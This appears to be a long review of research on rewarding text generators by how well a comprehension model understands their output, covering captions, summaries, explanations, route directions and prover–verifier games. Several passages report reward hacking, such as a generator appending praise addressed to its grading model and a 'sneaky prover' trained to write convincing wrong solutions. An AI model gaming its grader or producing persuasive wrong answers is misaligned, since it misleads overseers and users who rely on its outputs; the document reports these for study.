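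Extra terms in the reward can damage grammar too. Stöpler and colleagues trained a speaker to summarise passages so that a frozen listener model could answer questions about them. A strong length penalty made the summaries drop many small grammatical words. A penalty based on how improbable the text was under the listener model caused much less of this, because clipped sentences are themselves improbable.

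### When language models talk to each other

Larger language models show similar problems. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a version of the game Among Us, in which crewmates have to find the impostor among them. A crewmate's message earned a reward if it made the others more confident about who the impostor was. When the KL penalty used in training was too weak, the discussions turned into random tokens within a few rounds of training.

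Another failure, which involved no strange language, sometimes arose when all the crewmates learned together. They developed a convention of staying silent, so only the impostor spoke, and they voted out whoever said anything. This won nearly every game at first, but it would have failed against an impostor who knew the convention. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate frozen while the others learned. That crewmate kept talking as before, so the others could no longer treat speech as a sign of guilt.

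A stronger KL penalty would keep the random tokens out, but it would also limit what the model can learn. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that any cap on drift from human language lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They studied models that write out their reasoning and earn a reward for correct answers. The proof works because the highest reward requires putting all the probability on one answer, which human language never does. It therefore doesn't establish how much a particular cap lowers the highest reward, and the reduction could be small.

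Their experiments suggest that drift is less likely when a model is already fairly good at the task before training. They trained three small models on school mathematics and measured how well other models could guess the final answer from part of the written reasoning. For two of the models, reasoning learned from rewards was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation. The third could already solve many of the problems before training, and its reasoning stayed about as easy to follow. ANTOR's generator was also fairly good at its task before reinforcement learning began, which may be another reason its English stayed plain. The comparison is loose because no listener supplied the reward in the mathematics experiments.

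Private conventions can be useful when both sides can learn them. People who repeatedly describe the same things to each other shorten their descriptions as they go. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained language models to do the same. By the sixth repetition, their messages were much shorter, and their accuracy was close to that of the original models. Someone who calls a booking line once has no earlier conversation to learn such shorthand from.

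Language models can even develop a code without any change to their weights. In *GlossoGen* (2026), Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues had pairs of models treat an imaginary alien. One model could see the symptoms and the other had the list of treatments, and every character they sent used up time. The pairs kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round, but often invented codes when they had only 150 and could discuss their messages between rounds. For example, GPT-5.4 sent "@L12gA" as an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

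Newcomers could learn such a code by watching earlier rounds, without seeing the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on it. Llama 3.3, an older and weaker model, never invented a code but could sometimes use one that a stronger model had developed.

ANTOR's NLU module processes one sentence at a time and retains nothing from earlier ones, so freezing its weights is enough to stop it from learning a private code. A large language model whose context includes its earlier exchanges with the generator could learn such a code even with frozen weights. To keep its interpretations fixed, a designer would also have to clear that history before each new utterance.

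## Which other tests of comprehension can serve as the reward?

ANTOR can score a sentence by counting triples because a booking system has a short, fixed list of things to say. There is no such list for photographs, river-level charts or explanations of a mathematical problem. For texts like these, researchers give the comprehension model a task that it should manage only if the text has conveyed its content, and they reward the generator when the model succeeds. They have used four main kinds of task:

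| Task | What the comprehension model receives | What counts as understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | The text, and questions about its subject | Correct answers |
| Picking the target | The text, and several candidates | Choosing the candidate that the text describes |
| Predicting behaviour | A description of a person or a model | Correct predictions of what they will do |
| Following an explanation | A problem and an explanation | Giving the known solution a high probability |

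### Answering questions about an image

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained a generator with 3 billion parameters to write captions for images. A text-only language model then answers multiple-choice questions about each image with nothing but the caption to go on. If a question asks for the colour of a frisbee, the model can answer it when the caption mentions a red frisbee, but otherwise it has to guess. The reward is the share of correct answers:

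R(c) = (1/N) · Σ 1[ L(c, qₖ) = aₖ ]

Here c is the caption, L(c, qₖ) is the text-only model's answer to question qₖ, and aₖ is the correct answer. Each term in the sum is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program draws N questions for each caption and shuffles the answer options every time, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. The captions' average score on five benchmarks rose from 47.3 per cent with one draw to 48.4 per cent with four, and eight draws did not raise it further.

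A question is useful only if the answer depends on the image. Most people could guess the colour of the grass in a photograph, for example, without seeing it. Xing and colleagues had a large model write the questions and kept only those that a smaller model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, which left about 75,000 images. This filter can't catch every question that is answerable without the image. If a model can guess the answer from the wording 70 per cent of the time, the question still has a 30 per cent chance of passing a single check without the image. But these questions do little harm, because training compares captions of the same image, and a question that the text-only model can answer without any caption adds about the same amount to each caption's score.

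Training the generator raised the share of questions from 11 benchmarks that a text-only model answered correctly using its captions from 39.9 to 48.3 per cent. Captions from a model with 72 billion parameters gave the same result. The gain was largest for infographics, where the score rose from 40.2 to 64.8. However, the answering model was a fine-tuned version of the one that had supplied the reward, so this test doesn't show how well the captions work for other models.

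In a more independent test, Xing and colleagues trained new vision-language models on a million of the captions and then had them answer questions about images they were shown. These models averaged 59.7 per cent on 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 and 56.7 per cent for models trained on two existing caption collections. When the images were the same and only the captions differed, the advantage was still 2.0 to 2.8 points. It also appeared with a language model and an image network from other developers, so the captions also helped models that were not closely related to the one that gave the reward.

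One question per image is enough to get most of the gain. It raised the average on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0 per cent, and three questions raised it to 48.5. This is probably because the generator never sees the questions. If an image shows a dog and a frisbee, the generator has to describe both because the question could be about either.

Xing and colleagues also trained two generators on scores from models that grade captions directly. One grader gave higher scores to short captions, and its generator's captions shrank to just ":description". The other gave higher scores to long captions, and its generator learned to add passages unrelated to the image. On the 11 benchmarks, the first generator's captions scored 38.4 per cent and the second's scored 42.5 per cent, so training with the first grader made the captions less useful.

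### Saying everything, just in case

If the generator doesn't know what the questions will be, a longer caption is more likely to contain the answers. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extended the method to video and found that captions kept growing during training. More than 30 per cent became so long that the program had to cut them off. They therefore added a bonus for length to the reward:

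- 1 for a caption of up to 2,048 tokens
- 1 − (length − 2,048) / 1,024 for a caption of between 2,048 and 3,072 tokens
- 0 for anything longer

A weight sets how much this bonus counts relative to the share of correct answers. With the bonus, caption length stabilized, and the shorter captions did about as well on several video benchmarks. But the limit of 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, and the generator isn't penalized for adding words below it. The bonus therefore keeps captions from growing indefinitely, but it wouldn't produce one that a person would want to read under a photograph.

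The question-answering reward also encourages guessing, as exams without negative marking do. Suppose the generator can't make out an object, and its best guess has a 40 per cent chance of being right. If there is a four-option question about the object, a caption that states the guess will lead to the correct answer about 40 per cent of the time. If the caption leaves the object out, the text-only model has to guess and has a 25 per cent chance of being right. If there is no question about the object, a wrong guess in the caption doesn't lower the reward. Unlike ANTOR's reward, which falls when a sentence conveys a false triple, this reward has no deduction for false statements.

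The results for video captions fit this account. Yang and colleagues had a language model compare captions with detailed reference descriptions. Recall is the share of reference details that the caption mentions, and precision is the share of the caption's details that the references support.

| Benchmark | Recall, before → after (%) | Precision, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
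| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to errors and occasional inventions in the longer captions, and partly to true details missing from the references. The table doesn't show how much each contributes. On an image-captioning benchmark, a measure of factual accuracy rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage of the image rose from 59.3 to 73.7, so denser captions aren't necessarily less accurate.

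The choice of questions also determines what the generator learns to mention. For video, Yang and colleagues included questions about when things happen, such as when a man first opens a door. On a benchmark of event timing, the score obtained from the captions rose from 10.4 to 21.4 per cent, while a model nearly 60 times as large scored 16.9 per cent. When they trained the generator only on images, the scores obtained from its video captions improved much less on such questions.

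Stöpler and colleagues ran into padding as well when they trained their summariser on a frozen listener's answers. The generator's score was

(1 − λ) · match − λ · (summary length / passage length)

where "match" measures the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one, and λ sets the strength of the length penalty. With λ at zero, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70 per cent of it, and their wording moved closer to the original. In a preliminary run, one generator simply copied the whole passage. Copying gives the listener all the information, but the generator learns nothing about explaining it.

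The penalty has to be strong enough to discourage copying but not so strong that the generator leaves out what the listener needs. When λ is 0.1, adding text equal to a tenth of the passage increases the reward if it raises the match by just 0.011. When λ is 0.5, the same addition has to raise the match by 0.1. With λ at 0.5 or more, the generator cut so much that the listener's answers were worse than before training.

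Stöpler and colleagues hoped that rewarding the generator for being understood would also teach it grammar, much as other people's reactions may help children learn to speak. Neither of their two measures of grammar improved. When the generator had been trained on only a small amount of text beforehand, the reward never rose and the output soon became nonsense.

The questions have to stay hidden from the generator. In a test before training, the listener was given several versions of the text and answered best when the text was only the correct answer. A generator that knew the question would therefore get the highest reward by writing only the answer and summarising nothing else.

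### Picking one series out of four

A reward based on questions can't be better than the questions. In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this with captions for time series, which are measurements over time such as river flow or electricity demand. They had a model write ten questions for each of about 10,000 line charts. Only 28 per cent of the questions passed a check against the underlying numbers, and most of those were merely about which of four intervals contained the highest or lowest point.

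Their own reward needs no questions. The generator, again a 3-billion-parameter model, writes a caption for a line chart. A frozen 14-billion-parameter language model then receives the caption and four series as plain lists of numbers, and has to pick the series the caption describes. It does this four times, with the true series in a different position each time, and the reward is proportional to the number of correct picks. This is a reference game in which the speaker, here the generator, doesn't see the other candidates.

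The choice of the three wrong series, the distractors, largely determines what the generator learns. Zhang and colleagues first considered making them from the true series by shuffling its values, reversing it, or cutting it up and rearranging the pieces. But the comprehension model picked the true series 72.5 per cent of the time without any caption, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, presumably because the altered series looked artificial. With distractors like these, even an empty caption would earn nearly three quarters of the maximum reward, so a good caption could add little.

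They therefore used real series of the same length as the true one. A program leaves out any series that shares a long stretch of data with the true one, then finds the eight whose average, spread, lowest value and highest value are closest to it. At each training step, it makes a new draw of three from these eight. When Zhang and colleagues removed the captions from a similar test, two other models picked the true series 18 to 29 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

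Distractors can also be too different from the true series, which makes the test too easy. When Zhang and colleagues drew them at random from all series of the same length, the generator earned a higher reward than with close distractors, almost the maximum, but its captions were worse on every measure. A random distractor often has much higher or lower values than the true series, so a caption only has to give the approximate level. With close distractors, all four series have about the same level, so the caption has to describe the dips and peaks.

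The next table compares this reward with three alternatives, with training starting from the same generator each time. The scores for picking the right series are averages over two held-out comprehension models. "Implied" is the share of reference captions that a model judges to be implied by the generated caption. Each cell gives results on two benchmarks, BEDTime and CaTS-Bench.

| Training | Right series picked (%) | Reference captions implied (%) |
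|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 / 75.1 | 29.6 / 35.2 |
| Imitating captions from a 72-billion-parameter model | 57.0 / 76.0 | 28.1 / 40.8 |
| Reward for answered questions | 44.8 / 59.9 | 28.6 / 29.9 |
| Reward from a model that grades captions | 54.4 / 69.4 | 11.8 / 3.3 |
| Reward for picking the right series | 70.9 / 88.6 | 40.0 / 61.1 |

The improvement extended to models that did not give the reward. On BEDTime, success rose by 12.4 points for the model that gave the reward and by 15.8 and 15.9 points for the two held-out models. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct a series, or to forecast its next values, from the caption alone. Compared with captions from the other fine-tuned generators, the new captions gave the lowest error in all eight tests, although in one the difference was too small to be conclusive.

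The comparison is less fair to the question-answering reward than it looks. Training with that reward did raise the generator's share of correct answers from 29 to 62 per cent. But the questions were nearly all about the timing of features, and in the published example the generator's caption lists 21 points in time without a single value. CapRL's questions about images covered much more. The result shows that poor questions make a poor reward, and questions are likely to be poor wherever current models understand the subject badly. Zhang and colleagues also trained each generator only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

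The grading model was easier to exploit. After training on its scores, the generator ended 99.9 per cent of its captions with a paragraph addressed to the grader, typically praising the description as precise and complete. These paragraphs made up 44 per cent of the text. The generator wrote no such paragraphs when the reward was for picking the right series, because praising a caption doesn't help show which of the four series it describes. The captions written for the grader were still second best in five of the eight reconstruction and forecasting tests, so the rest of their text was informative.

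Picking the target has its own weakness because the caption only has to fit the true series better than the other three. If it gets one dip wrong but describes the rest well, the comprehension model will probably still choose correctly. The generator also gets no extra reward for mentioning what all four series have in common, even if a person would want to know it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward doesn't guarantee that every statement is correct, and advise checking captions against the data before making important decisions.

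The comprehension model also has to be good enough at the task. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model with versions of 7 or 3 billion parameters, the generated captions implied no more of the reference captions after training than before. The smaller models often picked the wrong series even when given good reference captions, so the reward was mostly noise.

### Predicting answers and refusals

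A description of a person is useful if it helps someone predict what that person will do. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this idea to school pupils. One language model, the encoder, receives a pupil's past answers and writes a summary of what the pupil knows. A second, the decoder, receives only the summary and predicts whether the pupil will answer other questions correctly. The encoder's reward is the accuracy of these predictions. The reward can also include a penalty for long summaries and a bonus for including certain sections.

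In the main training experiment, the decoder predicted the answers to 20 questions that the encoder had not seen. If those answers had been in the encoder's input, the summary could have just listed them without explaining why the pupil made mistakes.

Berthon and van der Schaar trained the encoder on 800 simulated pupils whose skills and misconceptions they had set. The frozen decoder soon made better predictions from the encoder's summaries than GPT-4o did from its own. In GPT-5's comparisons with the pupils' true profiles, the summaries became more accurate and specific about which skills a pupil had mastered. They did not become significantly better at identifying misconceptions, even though describing misconceptions was a main reason for using words instead of a table of scores.

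One simulated pupil failed at division and at sums involving 6 or negative numbers, and forgot to carry in addition. The trained encoder's summary included the trouble with division and negative results, and also difficulty in multiplying by 6 or 7, which is partly right. But it omitted carrying and described the pupil as excelling at addition. Such omissions may reduce the reward only slightly if few of the 20 questions depend on the missing information. Yet knowing that the pupil forgets to carry could help a teacher more than a slightly better forecast of the pupil's marks. Berthon and van der Schaar found that an extra reward could make the encoder state misconceptions explicitly.

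Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to a language model's descriptions of itself in *Self-CTRL*. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 how it handles a category of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it actual requests of that kind. They rewarded the model when its response complied with the rule it had stated, as judged by a jury of copies of the same model.

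A rule can pass this test even if no one could use it to predict what the model will do. In early attempts, the model often ended up giving its principle as "be safe", whatever the category. Almost any response can count as safe under some interpretation, so the rule and the behaviour never clearly conflict. Pres and colleagues reduced the reward for such rules by telling each juror to follow a different ethical theory. The jurors then give mixed verdicts on a vague rule, but should all agree on a precise one. The researchers also had the model state what it would refuse, what it would provide and under which conditions.

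The trained rules were tested with Google's Gemini, which had not been on the jury. Gemini read each rule and wrote one request that the model should refuse under that rule and one that it should accept. Before training, the model refused only 36 per cent of the requests it should have refused. After training on explanations, it refused 92 per cent and still accepted 99 per cent of those it should have accepted.

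In that experiment, training changed the rules while aiming to keep the behaviour the same. Pres and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the model to follow its rules. The model became much safer, but Gemini predicted its responses to 400 borderline requests less accurately with the rules than without them. If training can change both the description and the behaviour, a model can also become perfectly consistent by saying it refuses everything and then doing so. Pres and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary refusals to prevent this.

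The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses and some that it complies with. Another model, Qwen3, complied with nearly every request, so there were few refusals for its rules to explain, and vague rules scored as well as precise ones.

A simpler experiment replaced the jury with a formula. The model had learned to simulate flips of coins with different biases, and it had to state how often each coin came up heads. The reward was the log probability of its own simulated flips under the stated bias. On ten coins left out of this training, its stated biases matched the simulated flips about as well as the biases stated by a model trained directly on the true biases of the training coins. This method has no comprehension model to exploit, but it works only when the whole message is a number.

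### Explanations for a student model

An explanation should help someone who doesn't yet know the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes a method in which the generator is a teacher. It receives a problem and its solution, usually in mathematics or programming, and writes an explanation that leads from the problem to the solution. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the main part of the teacher's reward is the log probability that the student gives to the known solution. Prover–verifier training, a related method, instead rewards solutions that a weaker model can check.

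The simplest way to make the solution probable is to state it in the explanation. To discourage this, Cetin and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities for each next word of the explanation. One comes from the teacher, which knows the solution, and the other from the student, which sees only the problem and the explanation so far. The full reward is

R = S − λ · D

where S is high when the solution is probable for the student, D measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and λ sets its weight. Suppose the problem asks for the range of a function, and the teacher begins by announcing the right number. If the teacher gives that number a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, the divergence at that word is about 5.9, treating all other words as one alternative. If the explanation first works out the lowest value of the function, the student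 may give the same number a probability of 0.5. The divergence is then only about 0.4.

This penalty, unlike ANTOR's KL penalty, keeps each step close to what the student could have predicted, so the teacher can't skip the reasoning. Cetin and colleagues also use the ordinary KL penalty.

Both parts of the reward combine an average with the worst single value. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens, and only one of them is the number that matters. If the student gives that number a probability of 0.01 and every other token 0.99, the average log probability is −0.10, which looks excellent, but the lowest value is −4.6, which reveals the problem. Similarly, the average divergence over a long explanation could stay low despite one unexplained leap, but the maximum would be high.

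During this training, the student's weights don't change, so the reward measures how well the student can follow an explanation it is given. To test whether a student can also learn something from the explanations that it can use on new problems, Cetin and colleagues later trained new students on them and gave these students three tests in mathematics and science. They compared them with students trained on the filtered and edited reasoning of much larger models.

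| Student | Number of problems | Average with edited reasoning (%) | Average with the teacher's explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1,000 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 17,000 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 1,000 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion parameters | 17,000 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The teacher had only 7 billion parameters, and its explanations needed no editing. They also helped students more than four times as large as the student that supplied the reward. The advantage is small with 17,000 problems, though. On one of the three tests, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it is one extra problem for students of either size.

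### When the reader is a machine

All these studies used models as readers in their main experiments. The best evidence that such rewards help people comes from tests of picking the target, in which Andreas and Klein, Lazaridou and colleagues, and Wright and Suhr had people take the listener's place. Guo and colleagues gave people questions to answer but did not train a generator on the results. Text about time series can be useful to people. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which neonatal intensive-care staff chose better treatments from written summaries than from graphs. Nobody has yet given clinicians captions from a generator trained to help a model pick out the right series.

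Some of these texts are meant for models to read. CapRL's captions serve mainly to train other models, and the teacher's explanations are for student models. An explanation that a person would find hard to follow is still successful if the student model learns from it.

Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, describe a clear case from LinkedIn, the professional network. A small language model ranks job advertisements by how well they match a search, and long advertisements slow it down. Another model therefore summarises the advertisements in advance. Its reward is

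R = −KL( p_summary ‖ p_full ) − w · ( summary length / full length )²

where p_summary and p_full are the probabilities of a match that the frozen ranking model gives after reading the summary and the full text. The summary has conveyed enough if the ranking model reaches the same verdict as before. With w at 0.4, the value that LinkedIn chose, a summary half as long as the advertisement loses 0.1, and one a tenth as long loses only 0.004.

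The trained model shortened the advertisements by 93 per cent, and the quality of the top ten results fell by 2 per cent. Asking the same model for a summary without this training shortened them by only 52 per cent and lowered quality by 2.5 per cent. Leaving out the description lowered quality by 9 per cent. Most summaries were still well-formed text, and terse notes appeared only when the length penalty was high. The model also tended to summarise in English even when the advertisement was in another language. That would be a serious fault in a summary for job seekers, but it did not harm the ranking, because the ranking model was trained on English advertisements.

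Even when a summary is written for a ranking model rather than a person, the model's errors can harm the person searching for a job. If the model misranks a full advertisement, the reward favours a summary that it misranks in the same way, and the person may never see the job.

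## How closely do comprehension models match human readers and listeners?

A summary for LinkedIn's ranking model can suit that model's habits, because a machine is its reader. When people are the readers, the comprehension model has to fail on the sentences that people would fail on. *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (2021) has a formal version of this requirement. A model m can stand in for a listener g if

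m(x, o) ≈ g(x, o)

for every message x in every context o. That includes the cases in which the listener gets the message wrong. When the model and the listener have different architectures, there may be no setting of the model's parameters that achieves this.

A model can understand language well and still not closely match human listeners. Suppose callers understand 80 of 100 sentences. A model that understands all 100 agrees with the callers on 80, while a model that understands only 75, all of them among the callers' 80, agrees on 95 (the 75 that both understand and the 20 that neither does). The weaker model is therefore the better stand-in. The perfect model would also be useless as a source of reward, because it would give every sentence the same score.

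Callers benefit from the training only if the wordings that get higher scores are also the ones they understand better.

### Directions through a building

Route directions allow a direct comparison because people and programs can both try to follow them. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) gave 37 people written directions through photographed buildings, which they explored on a screen by moving from one panorama to the next. Three people tried each set of directions, for a total of nearly 12,000 attempts. Some directions came from Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, two neural networks trained on human directions, and some from a template program that had a list of the objects along the route. People wrote the rest, and the researchers deliberately damaged some of these.

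The table gives results for new routes in buildings that the networks had seen in training:

| Source of the directions | Words | Reached the goal (%) | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower | 25 | 42.3 | 3.64 |
| EnvDrop | 22 | 47.7 | 3.83 |
| Templates | 71 | 43.6 | 3.48 |
| People, with objects swapped | 55 | 51.3 | 3.33 |
| People, with words such as "left" and "right" swapped | 55 | 58.9 | 3.67 |
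| People, with phrases dropped, repeated or reordered | 52 | 62.6 | 3.85 |
| People | 54 | 75.1 | 4.25 |

People got lost more often with either network's directions than with human directions that had left and right swapped. In unfamiliar buildings, only 35.8 and 42.3 per cent of people reached the goal using the two networks' directions. Yet most of the best route-following programs of the time were trained partly on these directions and became better at following human directions as a result.

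People gave the ratings after each attempt, when asked whether the directions contained mistakes. They rated EnvDrop's directions higher than those with left and right swapped, although the share who reached the goal was 11 percentage points lower with EnvDrop's. People probably noticed the swapped words and worked out the right way from the rest of the text. EnvDrop's directions were less than half as long, and a missing turn is harder to notice than a wrong one.

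Ratings are even weaker evidence of comprehension when the raters already know the route. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), generated directions averaged 5.2 out of 6 over 640 samples, close to expert human writing. The raters had watched a video of the route and had a map of it. Their scores are good evidence that the directions matched the route, but nobody had to use the directions to find the way.

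### Can a program predict who gets lost?

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues also checked which automatic scores predict whether people reach the goal. They used Kendall's τ, which compares directions in pairs. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

so τ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. BLEU and three similar measures of overlap with human text had a τ of about zero. For the success of a single route-following program, τ was between 0.15 and 0.19, and for the average of three programs it was between 0.20 and 0.24. At 0.22, the score identifies the better of two sets of directions 61 per cent of the time, whereas a coin toss would manage 50. The calculation appears to mix directions for different routes. If so, some of the agreement may only reflect that certain routes are hard for everyone, which doesn't help a generator choose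 its words.

The programs were even less reliable at ranking the sources of directions by their average results. With three programs, the plausible range for τ ran from −0.33 to 0.39, so the ranking could have been partly backwards. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues point out that several of the sources wrote in styles unlike the programs' training data. The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning, which gradually changes a generator's style, so the comprehension model has to detect whether the new style is clearer than the old one.

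Zhao, Anderson and colleagues also trained a model to judge whether directions fit a route, using human directions, damaged versions of them and altered routes. The model scored the correct route above its reverse 93 per cent of the time. When it had to distinguish good directions from bad ones, including some from the networks that had led people astray, the figure was 74 per cent. The errors researchers plant are apparently easier to detect than the ones generators make. They nevertheless suggest using this model as a reward for reinforcement learning, since it predicted people's success about as well as three route-following programs when all the directions came from the networks.

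Measures that failed this test are still in use. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) evaluates generated directions with BLEU and the same three overlap measures, and also by how much the directions help programs navigate.

### Choosing directions with several followers

Even a weak prediction of human success can be worth using. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023), in *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*, first tested whether generators failed to produce good directions or produced some but failed to pick them out. They compared each generator with two improved versions. One had a human-written text among its candidates but still made its own choice. The other had only its own candidates, but people's success in following them determined the choice.

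The generators could already write directions that people could follow, but they often ranked other candidates higher. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé therefore used route-following programs to choose among the candidates, which raised people's success rate by 11 per cent and closed 36 per cent of the gap to human-written directions. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) had used the same idea earlier, with ten listener models.

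A rough calculation shows how a weak score can help this much. If scores and true clarity are normally distributed, a τ of 0.22 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. The highest-scoring of ten candidates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in score, and so about 0.52 above it in clarity. Choosing that candidate would move a typical set of directions from the median to about the 70th percentile.

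The remaining gap is harder to close because route-following programs learn from directions that people wrote, but here they have to judge directions that a machine wrote, which may be quite different. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé conclude that training on human text alone will not produce a reliable listener.

### Speech over a babble of voices

In 2024, Chingacham and colleagues developed a method that uses an acoustic score to choose the paraphrase whose sound is best preserved in a babble of voices. To compare this score with human hearing, they asked 24 native English speakers to type what they heard. Six people heard each sentence, and the noise was 5 dB louder than the speech. One test used 30 sentences picked at random, and the other used the 30 whose acoustic scores had improved most.

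| Sentences | Acoustic score, paraphrase relative to original | Human recognition, paraphrase relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30 | 1.07 | 1.06 (not significant) |
| 30 with the largest gains in score | 1.22 | 1.70 |

In the second group, the share of speech that people recognised rose from 0.47 to 0.66, an increase of 40 per cent. The ratio in the table is higher because it is the average of the ratios for each sentence, which can be very large for sentences that people could hardly hear at first.

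On the random sentences, people's recognition improved by about as much as the acoustic score did. But 30 sentences are too few to distinguish a 6 per cent gain from chance, so this result doesn't show that the score is wrong. These sentences were also easier to hear before paraphrasing, which left less room for improvement. Across both groups, paraphrasing helped people more when the original sentence had a low score.

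The score omits a sentence's length and predictability, which Chingacham and colleagues had earlier used, along with its sound, to model how well people heard it. In the random group, the paraphrases were 16 per cent longer than the originals and tended to be less predictable, although the difference in predictability was not significant. Both changes usually make speech harder to follow, so they may have cancelled some of the acoustic benefit. They can't be decisive, though, because the paraphrases in the other group were even longer and people still heard them much better.

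The results support choosing words by how well their sound survives noise. Neither study used a speech recogniser as the listener, so the results don't establish that a recogniser's mistakes, which ANTOR used, resemble those of people.

### Models that understand more than people

Programs that follow directions have improved a lot. The best listener in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* followed at most 34 per cent of directions that were several sentences long. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 39 of 50 routes (78 per cent) from R2R, the collection on which Zhao, Anderson and colleagues based their tests, and 46 of 50 (92 per cent) from a similar collection. People following human directions in the 2021 study succeeded 75 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough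 because the routes and the rules for moving differed, but lack of ability is no longer the main reason to distrust such a listener.

A stronger listener model rejects fewer directions that people could follow, but it may also accept more directions that people could not follow. Its success rate alone doesn't show whether this happens, because a model and a group of people could each complete 75 per cent of routes and get lost on different ones.

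Unreadable prompts are the extreme case of a model understanding more than people. *RLPrompt* trained a small network, attached to a frozen language model, to write prompts of two or five tokens. The reward depended on how well a second model classified texts, such as film reviews, with only 16 training examples for each category, and did not take readability into account. The five-token prompts led to better classification than human-written prompts and instructions on every data set in the main comparison, although many were gibberish.

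Duan, Zhao and colleagues used their unreadable strings to extend this from prompts to messages. Comparing people and models on ordinary text can't reveal such differences, because both may understand nearly every sentence the clerks wrote. The mismatch will then appear only when a generator begins to write other kinds of sentences.

### Making a model understand less

A designer can try to weaken the comprehension model until it fails as often as people do, but it is harder to make it fail on the same texts. ANTOR's A1 listener, for instance, probably still understood many words that a beginner would not know. Models that grade difficulty can also rate texts as easier than people find them, as the one in the Russian simplification study did with science texts.

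Simulated users raise the same problem for whole tasks. A simulator that completes more tasks may be a worse imitation of a user. *COGENT* (2026) lists how a new user simulator and two alternatives did on 43 tasks. On one task the new simulator failed and both alternatives succeeded, while on another only the new simulator succeeded. In each case, at most one of the two outcomes can match that of a typical person. There are usually eight recordings of people for each task, but the list doesn't include their success rates, so readers can't tell from it which simulator has trouble on the same tasks as people.

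Another way to weaken the reader is to use a much smaller model. The best-known experiment of this kind included a large test with people.

### Solutions for a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier reads a problem and a worked solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Scoring a solution is a different task from recovering a dialogue act, but in both cases the reward depends on what a second model can get from the text.

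The prover plays two roles, according to its instructions. As the helpful prover it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the sneaky prover it should write wrong ones that do. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
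2. Train the prover by PPO against this verifier, in both roles, with a small KL penalty.

For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let V′ be a solution's score from the verifier minus the average score of the batch. The reward is

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
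- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average, whereas a reward based only on correctness would give that solution full marks.

OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky prover improved. In a word problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third round, it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and concluded that the father was 75. The later arithmetic is all correct, so someone who checked only the calculations would accept the answer.

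### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 people judged whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would succeed half the time. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

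Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and with a model rewarded only for correct answers. The model rewarded only for correctness solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from its most heavily trained version as they did with less optimised solutions. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round, and people needed less time to judge them. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the original model's solutions. The paper's graphs show accuracies between about 65 and 85 per cent.

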